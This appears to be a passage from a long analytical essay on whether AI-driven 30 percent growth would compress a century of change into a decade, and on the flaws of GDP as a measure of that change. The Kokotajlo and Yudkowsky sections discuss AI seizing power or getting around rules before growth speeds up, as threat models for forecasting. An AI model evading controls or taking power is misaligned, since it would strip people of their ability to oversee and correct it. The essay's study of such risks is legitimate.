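The gap matters much more for slow decisions. Governments opened the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. If they had taken as long while technology moved ten times as fast, 230 years' worth of technical progress would have happened between the first use of the bomb and the main treaty to limit its spread. So the argument is stronger for laws and treaties than for the crises that MacAskill and Moorhouse use to illustrate it.

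They argue that a compressed century would be harder to handle than a slow one, but not that it would be worse. In the interview MacAskill goes further, saying that he expects the change to be too fast and recommends slowing it. He suggests about 10 percent a year as a good growth rate, partly because China has already experienced it. A decade at that rate would produce as much growth as about 32 years at the ordinary world rate.

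### A working life at 30 percent

Human life is one of the things that would not speed up with the economy. Someone who works from 25 to 65 while the world economy grows by 3 percent a year retires in an economy 3.3 times as large as the one they started in. At 30 percent a year, it would be about 36,000 times as large, which is nearly as much growth as in all the time since the last ice age. If the population stayed the same, an average income of 10,000 dollars would grow to about 360 million dollars.

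Energy and waste heat would stop growth before this happened. Even if each dollar of output took a hundredth of the energy it takes now, people would use 360 times as much energy as they do today, and waste heat would already be a serious problem at 100 times.

A run of 30 percent growth would therefore probably end partway through a person's career. If it stopped once output had grown a hundredfold, it would last about 17 and a half years, and a person who was 25 at the start would be 42 at the end. They would spend most of their adult life in an economy very different from the one they went to school in. They might no longer have a job, because growth this fast depends on machines doing nearly all the work.

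### More output or more inventions

Davidson writes of "technological and economic progress" as though the two went together. In the debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, Clancy likewise equates ten years of 20 percent growth with 90 years of technological progress, which he says was once enough to get from covered wagons to rocket ships. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a claim only about technology, and their argument doesn't depend on any particular rate of output growth.

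For the past century the difference mattered little, because output and technology grew together. In the usual production equation, growth of output per person equals growth of total factor productivity plus capital's share of income, about a third, times the growth of capital per person. Capital has grown about as fast as output. With output per person growing by 2 percent a year, that gives

2 = 1.33 + 1/3 × 2

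so better technology accounts for two thirds of the growth. When machines can do all the work, the share that multiplies the growth of capital rises from one third to 1. Then

30 = 0 + 1 × 30

is a possible economy too, and it contains no new inventions at all.

Forethought gives an example of growth above 30 percent a year. Suppose a set of automated factories can double itself in two years, and three quarters of the factories work on this while the rest make other things. The number of factories then grows by about 32 percent a year. Inventing the first automated factory would be an enormous achievement, but after that the economy can keep growing by more than 30 percent a year just by building more of them.

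MacAskill and Moorhouse measure technology by total factor productivity and take 1.25 percent a year as its ordinary growth rate. A century at that rate makes productivity about 3.5 times as high. Productivity would have to grow about 13 percent a year to rise that much in ten years. The table compares three economies, each with a constant population.

| | Technology, growth per year | Capital, growth per year | Output, growth per year | Ordinary technical progress in ten years |
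|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do all the work and copy themselves | 0 percent | 30 percent | 30 percent | none |
| People still do the work, and capital keeps pace with output | 13 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent | 100 years |
| Machines do all the work, and technology improves | 13 percent | 15 percent | 30 percent | 100 years |

An economy could go through a century of invention without reaching Davidson's threshold, as in the second row, or stay at the threshold for a decade without any new inventions, as in the first.

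Growth of the first kind could still change history. If one country grew by 30 percent a year and its rival by 3 percent, it could start with a tenth of the rival's output and overtake it in ten years. Forethought worries about this because authoritarian governments may be able to force people to save more, and more saving speeds up growth by copying. A country could also build far more of the weapons it already has. But living through this growth would be closer to what South Koreans experienced after 1960, when most of what was new to them already existed elsewhere, than to the changes of 1925 to 2025.

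### How much invention would come with the growth

Some of the machine workers would probably do research, so the first row of the table is an extreme case. Forethought's equation for research gives an idea of how much they would add. In the long run,

growth of technology = λ × growth of research effort / *d*

Here λ is 0.75, below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. *d*, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, is 2.4. Research effort has been growing by about 4 percent a year, which gives 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 percent a year.

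If research effort grew by 30 percent a year, in step with output, technology would eventually improve about seven times as fast as it does now. Ten years at that rate would bring roughly 70 years of progress. For a full century of progress in a decade, research effort would have to jump about 21-fold at the start and then grow by 40 percent a year, for a 600-fold rise over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is well within reach, since even their conservative case has research effort rising ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. By their equation, that increase would bring more than 300 years of progress.

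The equation may be too generous when research effort grows this much. A footnote gives an alternative, credited to Trammell, in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to the logarithm of research effort. This describes a world where extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do, because the next experiment can't start until the last one has finished. If effort grows fivefold each year, it rises about ten-million-fold over the decade, and the growth of technology increases from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent by the end. The whole decade then brings about 70 years of progress, or somewhat less if ideas keep getting harder to find, which this version leaves out. Most of a century of progress is therefore possible even under the pessimistic equation, but the estimate of 300 years is much less secure.

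The progress would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse count average progress across fields, so a century's worth could arrive even if medicine and particle physics stood still, provided that mathematics, computing, theoretical economics and simulation-heavy sciences moved fast enough. Few people would recognise this as a repeat of the twentieth century, when so much depended on antibiotics, engines and fertiliser. MacAskill's example of a question that might stay open is what people should eat, because an ideal trial of how diet in early life affects lifespan would take 70 years.

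### What technology did not cause

MacAskill and Moorhouse count political movements and philosophy as "technological progress". Extra research would bring some items on their list forward much more than others. The hydrogen bomb could arrive as soon as physicists and engineers, human or AI, had worked out how to build one. Feminism was partly due to the contraceptive pill, but also to laws, wars and women's schooling.

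Decolonisation fits least well into a single decade. Patrice Lumumba, who became the Congo's first prime minister at independence in 1960, was born in 1925. If the century from 1925 to 2025 were compressed into ten years, the Congo would become independent in the middle of 1928, when he was about three. Many political changes happen only after people grow up under one set of rules and then reject it. Three or four generations had time to do so between 1925 and 2025, but ten years is too short for even one.

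Countries with access to the same inventions have also had very different politics. North and South Korea started from the same technology when they were divided in 1945, but the North became a hereditary dictatorship and the South eventually became a democracy. A faster supply of inventions would not have determined which of them became the democracy.

Even changes that technology caused can't always be sped up. Better medicine, sanitation and farming are the main reasons world population rose from 2 billion in the late 1920s to 8 billion in 2022. Faster research could not have fitted that growth into ten years, because people can't have children and grandchildren that fast.

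The argument therefore supports the claim that a century of technological change would fall within a decade, but not that a century of political change would too. For MacAskill and Moorhouse's purposes, that is more worrying than if both sped up together. In the twentieth century, governments founded the United Nations after a world war had shown them why they might want it, and they began to limit nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. In a compressed century, they would have the weapons without those years of experience.

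One reply is that AI could also work on politics, drafting treaties or constitutions as quickly as it designed weapons. But the slow part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was governments deciding whether to trust one another, not the drafting.

### Karnofsky's tens of thousands of years

Holden Karnofsky thinks a century of change in a decade is far too low an estimate. In Cold Takes' *"Most Important Century" Series*, he argues that advanced AI would probably bring explosive growth and scientific advance, and lead people quickly to "a deeply unfamiliar future". According to a published summary of his interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, AI that automates research could, within a few years, reach technology that would normally take tens of thousands of years to develop.

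Ten thousand years in five is a 2,000-fold compression, while Davidson and Forethought describe a tenfold one. The number makes more sense as an estimate of how long people would have needed to find everything that can be found, because it can't mean ten thousand years of ordinary growth. At 1.25 percent a year, that would multiply productivity by about 10^54, and Karnofsky himself has calculated that growth at 2 percent can't last 8,200 years.

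People also have a different role in the two accounts. In the Forethought paper, presidents and parliaments still make the decisions but have too little time for them. In Karnofsky's roadmap, *The most important century sequence introduction*, humans "as we know them" stop being the main force in world events during this century, and this is the last chance to shape how that happens. On that view, people would need to keep pace only before the transition, because afterwards they would no longer make the decisions.

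### Amodei's compressed 21st century

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a narrower claim in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks AI could give biology and medicine 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He counts the 5 to 10 years from when AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

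Amodei estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often, because a few people make most of them, often more than once, and because many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but nobody turned it into a gene-editing tool for about another 25 years.

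He also thinks the speed-up would have limits, because cells grow at their own rate, animal experiments take months, and some experiments have to follow others. So he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, though he is open to 1,000 years' worth in 5 to 10 years. Clinical trials worry him less, because much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines in about nine months.

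A reply on the forum page *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei assumes, without giving a reason, that AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best people for the whole period. If the objection is right, his estimate would be too low. But greater intelligence would not remove the delays he describes, since even a smarter biologist has to wait for experiments on mice to finish.

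For cancer, he assumes somewhat more than a speeded-up version of the present trend. He expects a compressed century to cut cancer death rates by 95 percent or more. They have been falling by about 2 percent a year, and at that rate they would fall by 87 percent in a century and take nearly 150 years to fall by 95 percent.

Amodei also sees slow institutions differently from MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes laws and habits mostly as delaying cures that people could otherwise have sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse think slow institutions are why people might make terrible decisions. Amodei has since moved closer to that worry, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to get.

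His boldest prediction is that people will live twice as long. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so he thinks another doubling, to 150, would be on trend for the twenty-first. He hopes for reliable biological signs of ageing, so that trials don't have to run for decades. If he is right, researchers could find treatments that extend life this much in ten years, but a person who was 75 then would need another 75 years to reach 150.

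## The case that output is the wrong measure of historical change

Suppose a company sold a five-dollar pill that added 30 years to a person's life, and all 8 billion people bought one. Sales would total 40 billion dollars, less than a twentieth of 1 percent of gross world product (GWP). Output would change more in later years, as people worked and saved for longer, but the effect in the first year would be easy to miss.

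People who distrust output as a measure of historical change worry that it could explode while people's lives changed little, or that AI could transform the world while growth stayed near 3 percent a year.

### Growth in what

Korinek, one of several economists Davidson asked to review his report before publication, responded to the 30 percent threshold in *Comments on GWP Growth* by asking "growth in what?" GDP and GWP count final goods, which are things people consume or capital goods, such as server farms, that help make those things later. They leave out intermediate goods, which producers use up in production. A baker's flour doesn't count separately, because the price of the bread already includes it.

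Korinek then imagines a highly intelligent AI system running in a data centre. The data centre is a capital good, but most of what the system uses, such as electricity and maintenance, is an intermediate good, like the flour. An economy could therefore produce more and more for the benefit of machines without adding much to GDP. If the machines also drove up the price of energy, real human GDP could fall. One of Korinek's central scenarios was an AI takeoff with a fairly stagnant human economy.

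He compares it to trade between two islands, one inhabited by humans and the other by AIs. The humans sell oil to the AIs and buy AI services, and the AIs' technology doubles every year. Suppose those services make up 5 percent of what the humans buy. If the quantity of services doubles in a year, it adds about 5 percentage points to the growth of human consumption, though higher energy prices offset some of that gain. Meanwhile, the AIs' own economy almost doubles.

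The accounting rules can also produce the opposite result, because capital goods count whether or not anyone benefits from them. Suppose an economy makes 75 units of consumer goods and 25 units of machines, at constant prices. If consumption grows by 3 percent a year and machine-building by 50 percent, total growth passes 30 percent in the fifth year. After ten years output is 15 times as large, but people consume only 34 percent more than at the start.

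Owners would have to keep investing without spending the returns, which private investors rarely do. A government preparing for war might do so, as might machines that owned themselves. The American economy in the Second World War was a mild case of this, because much of its extra output was weapons and the government rationed sugar, meat and petrol.

One remedy is to value output by the consumer goods it could buy. Machines whose prices fell as they multiplied would then add much less to measured growth. The choice of measure matters even in ordinary times. Valentinyi, Duernecker and Herrendorf found in *Measuring Aggregate Economic Activity* that the usual index and two measures in consumption units gave considerably different growth rates for the postwar United States.

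### Countries that grew by more than 30 percent

Guyana, a South American country of about a million people, has grown faster than any other economy in recent years. A group led by ExxonMobil began pumping oil from Guyana's offshore fields at the end of 2019. According to the International Monetary Fund's review *Guyana* (2025), growth averaged 47 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, which more than tripled the size of the economy. The economy grew by 19.3 percent in 2025, according to the Guyanese Department of Public Information's *Guyana’s economy grew by 19.3 per cent in 2025* (2026), and by 33.3 percent in the first half of 2026.

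Most of that growth was oil. In HGP Nightly News' *Guyana’s Economy Surges, but Growth Comes With Cost-of-Living Questions* (2026), the government's figures for the first half of 2026 show oil and gas growing by 41.3 percent and the rest of the economy by 10.1 percent. The total is a weighted average of the two:

0.74 × 41 + 0.26 × 10 ≈ 33

Oil and gas therefore had a weight of about three quarters. Services grew by 7.2 percent and manufacturing by 3 percent, while farming, forestry and fishing shrank slightly.

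Much of the oil money never reaches Guyanese households. *Offshore oil to drive Guyana economy to new heights in 2026* (King, Siniawski and Alexander, 2026) reported that the government expected revenue of about 2.79 billion dollars in 2026 from 309 cargoes of a million barrels each. At 60 dollars a barrel, those cargoes would sell for about 18.5 billion dollars, so the state would get roughly 15 percent. The rest covers the companies' costs and profits, but all of the oil counts towards Guyana's GDP.

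People's lives in Guyana did change. Unemployment fell from 12.8 percent in 2020, a pandemic year, to 6.2 percent in 2025, according to Cato (2026), in *IMF Report Claims Guyana’s Growth Is Reaching Workers, Households*, a local news account of the IMF's latest review. Fewer children were stunted. Over the four years from 2021, with help from state payments, pensioners' real incomes doubled and those of employed workers rose by 65 percent. The workers' gain was about 13 percent a year, much faster than wages grow almost anywhere else, but only a third as fast as the economy grew.

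Guyana's gains are also uneven, and the opposition disputes how widely they are shared. Food prices rose by 6.7 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the government report described in HGP Nightly News' *Food Prices Up 6.7%* (2026). Heavy rain flooded farms, and employers could not find enough skilled workers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guyana’s Boom Meets Its Geopolitical Test* (2026) warns of an "enclave economy", in which oil wealth appears in the national accounts without developing the rest of the country.

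Equatorial Guinea's economy more than doubled in 1997 alone, by the World Bank's figures, after oil companies developed its offshore fields. For years afterwards, the country had one of the widest gaps in the world between its average income and its rank on the United Nations' human development index, which combines income with health and schooling. The same president ruled before and after the boom. Libya's economy grew by more than 80 percent in 2012, but only because oil production resumed after the civil war of 2011.

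Such booms show that a country's economy can grow more than 30 percent in a year without the country going through a century's worth of historical change. They are weaker evidence about the whole world, which has no foreign suppliers or buyers and could hardly grow that fast without large changes in how people live.

### Apples and brass

Guyana's growth rate, like any other, was an average in which each good's growth is weighted by its share of spending. If people spend a fifth of their money on something, 1 percent more of it adds 0.2 percent to real output.

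But prices change, and the shares change with them. John Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) illustrates this with an economy that makes only apples and brass. In year 0, people buy three units of each at a dollar a unit. Then a better way to make brass cuts its price to 10 cents a unit, and people buy 15 units of it. The price and quantity of apples stay the same.

At the old prices, output triples from 6 dollars in year 0 to 18 in year 1. At the new prices, it grows by only 36 percent, from 3.30 dollars to 4.50. Both figures are correct. They differ because the 12 extra units of brass are worth four times as much as all the apples when brass costs a dollar, but less than half as much when it costs 10 cents.

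Now suppose the same thing happens in each of the next three years, with the price of brass falling tenfold and production rising fivefold. The table gives three growth rates for this economy.

| Year | Units of brass | Spending on brass, dollars | Growth at year 0 prices | Growth at year 4 prices | Chained growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.00 | | | |
| 1 | 15 | 1.50 | 200 percent | 0.04 percent | 102 percent |
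| 2 | 75 | 0.75 | 333 percent | 0.2 percent | 67 percent |
| 3 | 375 | 0.38 | 385 percent | 1 percent | 41 percent |
| 4 | 1,875 | 0.19 | 397 percent | 5 percent | 23 percent |

Over the four years, output grows 313-fold at the old prices and 6 percent at the new ones. It grows 5.8-fold in the last column, which uses chaining, the method American statisticians use now. Chaining calculates each year's growth at both that year's prices and the previous year's, takes the geometric average of the two, and multiplies the yearly results together.

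This economy grows by more than 30 percent every year when measured at the old prices, but never comes close to that at the new prices. Chained growth starts far above 30 percent and falls below it in the fourth year, even though brass-making keeps improving just as fast. Brass falls from half of all spending at the start to 6 percent at the end, so further progress in brass adds little to chained growth.

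Wentworth concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. Real US GDP has risen about sixfold since 1960, although he thinks a smartphone or a laptop, if anyone could have made one then, would have cost at least a hundred times the average income. He expects GDP to still look smooth after a huge jump in AI, because it would mostly measure whatever AI had not made cheap.

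He overstates the case, as his own caveat about chaining suggests. A chained index counts a revolution in full while people spend a lot on the product, and brass doubles output in its first year. The result also depends on people spending less on brass as it gets cheaper. If they had bought 20 times as much when the price fell tenfold, brass's share of spending and its effect on growth would both have risen.

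### The year America grew by 37 percent

The same thing happened in the United States with computers. Karl Whelan's *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (2000) calculates American growth in 1998 at the prices of different years. Growth was 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 6.5 percent at 1990 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices, which is above the 30 percent threshold.

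Whelan, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, explains that goods whose relative prices fall tend to grow fastest in quantity. The further back the base year, the more weight those goods get in measured growth. The effect became much larger in the 1980s, when government statisticians began to adjust computer prices for quality. If a new computer cost the same as last year's but ran twice as fast, they now recorded a large price cut.

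Statisticians used to deal with this by moving the base year forward every five years. Each move lowered recent growth rates and made the figures for earlier decades less accurate. The Commerce Department switched to chaining in 1996, which ended these revisions because chained growth doesn't depend on a base year.

Chaining doesn't settle which growth rate best describes a long transformation. Wentworth thinks starting-year prices are the right ones for judging how strange the future would look to people living now. Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, objects with the example of someone turning the oceans into orange juice. At about two dollars a litre, that much juice would be worth more than ten million times a year's world output. Trammell thinks the result would just be a weird world with free orange juice.

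### New goods, free goods and housework

A price index compares this year's price of a product with last year's, so it works poorly for products that nobody could buy last year. When a new drug goes on sale, the gain is the difference between having it and being unable to get it at any price. Statisticians usually start from the drug's first recorded price, which leaves that gain out. The omission is largest for free products. A free map application has no share of consumer spending, and improving it adds nothing directly to the total.

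Trammell points to a project in which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues try to fill the gap by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a product. He says such surveys would solve this part of the problem if they were done perfectly.

GDP also leaves out unpaid work at home. A restaurant meal adds its full price to GDP, but a meal cooked by a family adds only the cost of the ingredients. If a family bought a robot to cook and clean, GDP would count the purchase but not the robot's years of work. If the family rented the same robot by the hour from a company, all of that work would count. A country could therefore raise its measured growth by switching from owned robots to rented ones, even if the robots did no more work.

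### How better lives can mean slower growth

Statisticians could in principle correct for new goods and housework, but Trammell thinks there is a deeper problem that they can't fix. A real output index matches people's preferences exactly only if everyone, rich or poor, divides their money among goods in the same proportions. In practice, someone close to starving spends most of their income on food, while a billionaire spends hardly any of theirs on it.

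His example starts with an economy that makes only food, and its output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People soon have plenty of food, so they spend a growing share of their money on music. When music takes half of their spending, growth is 3 percent, and in the long run it falls to 1 percent. Nobody has lost any food, and everyone is better off than they would have been without the music.

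If the quartets then disappeared, people would have exactly as much food as if nobody had ever invented them. But measured output would be lower than it would have been without them, because the years of slow growth would remain in the record. Two countries with the same goods can therefore have had different real GDP growth, depending on the order of events.

This matters for explosive growth because AI might produce new kinds of goods faster than it multiplies old ones. Trammell thinks that, if machines could do everything, growth might become unimaginably fast or be slower than it is today. He puts the chance at about one in three that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, would hold measured growth down permanently. If that item were beaches, a ban on renting them would remove them from the index and make GDP growth explode again, though it would leave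 people worse off.

The quartet example is deliberately extreme, and many new goods, such as computers, have grown much faster than old ones. Still, it shows that measured growth could be low during very fast progress even if statisticians made no mistakes.

### A point of no return before the boom

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, focuses on risk in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He wants to know when people will lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, which he calls the point of no return. He argues that it could easily come years before economic growth speeds up, though it could also come years after.

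Faster growth and a loss of control would both result from more capable AI, but they might require different abilities and take different amounts of time. An AI system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace office workers, but it could still advise a political faction. Speeding up the world economy requires factories, new products and new firms that displace established ones, which could take longer than seizing power. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Governments might also keep their best AI secret, in which case it would add little to output however powerful it was.

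A decisive technology can make up a small share of measured output. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about 2 billion dollars, roughly 1 percent of one year's American output at the time.

Kokotajlo cites European conquest as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't speed up much until about 1850. Anyone who had waited for faster growth as a warning would have been at least 150 years late. The comparison with AI is loose, since Cortés had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies and smallpox killed a large share of the people he fought. Kokotajlo says the analogy is far from perfect.

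One objection is that growth should speed up before AI can seize power, because there are many more ways to be useful than to seize power. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth might require automating something like 30 percent of human tasks, and that at least one dangerous ability would probably be among the automated tasks by then. In Epoch AI's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year at about that level of automation. If that is right, any warning from growth would be very clear but would come late.

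He thinks the market value of the leading AI companies would be a better indicator. Investors can raise it as soon as they expect profits, years before the products reach many customers. But investors can be wrong, and a company's value is a poor guide to a government's secret project.

### Yudkowsky's ordinary growth

Yudkowsky expects roughly normal growth until AI suddenly kills everyone, because he thinks rules and habits would limit how much AI adds to output. An AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would hardly speed up its release, since trials and approval take most of the time. Self-driving cars add little to output while governments keep them off the roads. In his view, these limits would hold until some system became capable enough to get around the rules, and by then it would be too late to prevent disaster.

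He also doubts that a slightly weaker system would have slightly weaker effects. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful and would sell a weaker version first. He expects output to rise along with military and other power, and calls faster growth "a good barometer for other transformative effects". The forum discussion *Heretical thoughts on AI* cites this passage.

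Yudkowsky and Christiano have made few forecasts that would distinguish their views. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave less than 4 percent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025, though not under every condition the two had discussed. The world economy was still growing at about 3 percent a year.

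The result favours Yudkowsky's view of how abruptly new abilities arrive by about four to one. It is much weaker evidence about output, because Christiano had also thought the medal could come well before AI had large economic effects.

### What output has tracked

Economists who use GDP know about most of these problems, but they have a good reason to keep using it, because over long periods output per person has risen along with most of what people care about. By common estimates, world output per person has grown about sevenfold since 1900. In that time life expectancy at birth has risen from a little over 30 years to about 73, and the share of adults who can read from about one in five to nearly nine in ten.

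The economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow built a measure of welfare that combines consumption with leisure, life expectancy and inequality. Across countries, it had a correlation of 0.98 with income per person. Trammell cites their work and agrees that someone who had to start life in one of two random countries, or in one of two random decades in the same country, should nearly always hope for the one with the higher GDP.

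Income and life expectancy are less closely linked at high incomes. Costa Ricans live about as long as Americans on roughly a third of the income. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* argues that extra income also does little to improve wellbeing once people's needs are met. If so, a tenfold rise in output would change life much more for a farmer in Malawi than for an accountant in Ohio.

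Income also doesn't cause all of the improvement that goes with it. The demographer Samuel Preston found in 1975 that countries at a given income had much higher life expectancy in the 1960s than countries at that income in the 1930s. He credited rising income with only 10 to 25 percent of the world's gain in life expectancy between those decades, and the rest to other factors, such as better medicine and public health. Output was a fair guide to historical change because new knowledge tended to raise both incomes and life expectancy. It would be a worse guide if an economy grew by copying robots, because that growth can happen without new knowledge.

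Trammell objects that GDP's good record across countries and decades doesn't make it a good way to compare possible futures. If someone phoned from 2046 to say which of two futures had happened, he thinks we should often hope to hear that it was the one with slower growth. This is a reasonable warning about choosing a path for AI. It matters less for recognising an upheaval already under way, since an economy that doubled every two or three years would at least be very unusual.

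He is less critical of GDP as a measure of how fast the world would seem to be changing. If people's spending roughly follows their attention, he says, real growth might not be a bad proxy for that. But the exceptions are growing. For example, many people spend several hours a day on their phones, which account for only 2 or 3 percent of an American household's spending.

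## Whether people and institutions could keep pace

People could struggle to keep up with an economy growing by 30 percent a year. A welder may lose one job to a machine, then lose the next while still training for it. A parliament may spend six years on a law about products that firms stopped selling after two years. A president may have to answer an attack before anyone knows who launched it. There is a great deal of evidence on how people lived through growth of 8 to 10 percent a year, but less on how long rules take to make. The research on hurried decisions mostly concerns small choices in laboratories.

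### East Asia during the booms

The closest evidence on whether people could keep pace comes from Japan, South Korea and China, whose economies grew for decades at about a third of the explosive rate. The figures below are rounded from United Nations and World Bank estimates.

| | Japan, 1955–1973 | South Korea, 1960–1990 | China, 1978–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share living in towns and cities | 58 to 74 percent | 28 to 74 percent | 18 to 59 percent |
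| Births per woman | 2.4 to 2.1 | 6.0 to 1.6 | 2.9 to 1.6 |
| Government | same party in power throughout | authoritarian until 1987, then free elections | Communist Party throughout |

England and Wales took the whole nineteenth century to go from 34 to 78 percent urban. South Korea urbanized on the same scale in thirty years, while its output grew roughly twelvefold. At 30 percent a year, output would grow twelvefold in nine and a half years.

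Family size fell as South Korea's economy grew, and it kept falling, to 0.72 births per woman in 2023, the lowest of any country. The link between growth and family size is weaker in Japan and China. Japan's rate dropped from about 4.5 in 1947 to 2 in 1957, mostly before its boom, and China's halved in the 1970s, before its economic reforms began. Politics followed no common path either. Mass protests in June 1987 forced South Korea's rulers to accept direct presidential elections, but Japan was already a democracy when its boom began, and China has not become one.

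Young people did most of the adapting. In 2019 about 70 percent of South Koreans aged 25 to 34 had a college or university qualification, compared with about a quarter of those aged 55 to 64. The engineers at the electronics firms were largely the children and grandchildren of people who had farmed in 1960.

Many of the older generation did badly. About 40 percent of South Koreans over 65 have an income below half the national median, compared with about 14 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Counting the value of the homes they own lowers the poverty rate, but it is still high. The national pension began in 1988 and did not reach nearly all workers until 1999, so people who had spent the boom years in fields and workshops retired with few contributions or none. Many had put their savings into their children's schooling and expected the children to support them. Japan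 extended pensions to everyone in 1961, early in its boom, and its poverty rate among older people is about 20 percent by the same income measure. The timing of the pension laws probably explains part of the gap, though the two countries differ in other ways too.

Adults whose jobs disappear can take a long time to recover, even in an economy that grows slowly. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the 1980s. Five years later, they still earned about a quarter less than if they had kept their jobs. In five years of 30 percent growth, output would nearly quadruple. A student who began a four-year degree would graduate into an economy 2.9 times as large, and machines might have taken over the work the degree was for.

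### Compressed modernity

In *The Logic of Compressed Modernity*, the sociologist Chang Kyung-Sup (2022) argues that theories based on the West explain Asia badly, because Asian societies became modern in decades instead of centuries. In what he calls compressed modernity, change is fast, and old and new ways of life that followed one another in Europe exist side by side in one country and often in one family.

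South Korean governments spent little on welfare during the boom, so families paid for schooling, housing and the care of the old. Chang thinks this is one reason so many South Koreans now avoid marriage and children. They still value family life, but starting a family has become a heavy burden. Chang calls this "individualization without individualism" in a chapter heading of *The Risk of Compressed Modernity*.

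His argument also concerns safety. The Sampoong department store in Seoul collapsed in June 1995, about five years after it opened, and killed 502 people. Its owners had added a floor and heavy cooling equipment that the structure could not carry, and local officials had taken bribes to approve the changes. A bridge in the same city had fallen eight months earlier, killing 32. South Korea had building rules, but enforcement had not kept up with the pace of building.

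The Korea Society's *Korea's Compressed Modernity and Its Risks* quotes Chang's claim that rapid development had "existentially hazardous consequences in virtually all areas of public and private life". That is strong language for a country where life expectancy rose from about 55 in 1960 to 83. He also argues that South Korea owes its dynamism to how it coped with these hazards. The record largely supports him on both points, since South Koreans did keep up, though some of them were badly harmed.

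### What these cases can't show

In 1970, South Korea could study countries that had already gone through the changes it was about to face. Its officials could copy a pension scheme, a building code or a school curriculum, much as its firms copied machines. A world growing at 30 percent a year would have no richer country to copy.

The factories in these booms also needed human workers, so wages rose, and higher wages paid for schooling and better housing. Growth based on machine labour might not raise wages, and people would then have to rely on government support or their savings to adapt.

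The list of long booms also suffers from selection bias, because a country appears on it only if it held together well enough to keep growing. Iran's economy grew by about 10 percent a year from the early 1960s to the mid-1970s, and in 1979 a revolution overthrew the government. Historians disagree about how much the speed of change contributed. But anyone who looks only at Japan, South Korea and China will underestimate how often fast growth goes wrong.

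Time matters most, because East Asia adapted largely as one generation replaced another. A hundredfold rise at 30 percent a year would take less than one generation, so nearly everyone working at the end would have been alive at the start. The East Asian record therefore shows that most people can cope with about 10 percent a year if their children can do much of the adjusting, but it can't be used to estimate what would happen at three times that rate.

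### Laws, drugs and power lines

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The law took force in August 2024, but an amendment postponed its duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by sixteen months to December 2027. The table shows how much output would grow over that period and three others.

| | Years | Output at 3 percent a year | At 10 percent | At 30 percent |
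|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposal to high-risk duties | 6.6 | 1.2 times | 1.9 times | 5.7 times |
| New drug in the United States, first human trial to approval | 10.5 | 1.4 times | 2.7 times | 16 times |
| Minamata disease in Japan, first report to official cause | 12 | 1.4 times | 3.1 times | 23 times |
| SunZia power line in the American Southwest, proposal to construction | 17 | 1.7 times | 5.1 times | 87 times |

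At 3 percent growth, the world economy grows by 22 percent between the proposal of the EU's AI Act and the start of its duties for high-risk systems. At 30 percent, it would grow that much in nine months. European legislators would need to work about nine times as fast for the economy to grow no more during the process than it does now.

Output is a crude measure of how much a law's subject has changed, though. World output grew slowly while legislators worked on the AI Act, but AI changed a great deal. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after the Act was proposed. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. They have therefore already faced something like the problem that explosive growth would cause everywhere. The Act was late and much altered, but it did become law. About half of the 6.6 years comes after the law took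 force, while firms prepare and standards bodies write the technical details.

The drug figure is an average for 2011 to 2020 from BIO, an industry association. Regulatory review accounts for little of it, since the US Food and Drug Administration aims to finish an ordinary review within ten months of accepting an application. Trials, in which researchers wait to see what happens to patients, take most of the time. SunZia's developers, by contrast, spent most of the 17 years on permits and disputes over the power line's route. China has built longer lines in about three years. The American delay came from rules on land and consultation, which Americans could change.

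Minamata disease was mercury poisoning from a chemical factory on Japan's south-western coast. Doctors reported it in 1956, university researchers identified the mercury in 1959, and the government named the factory as the cause only in 1968. For most of that time, officials failed to act more from lack of will than from lack of knowledge. Once public anger had grown, the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed fourteen pollution laws in a single session in 1970.

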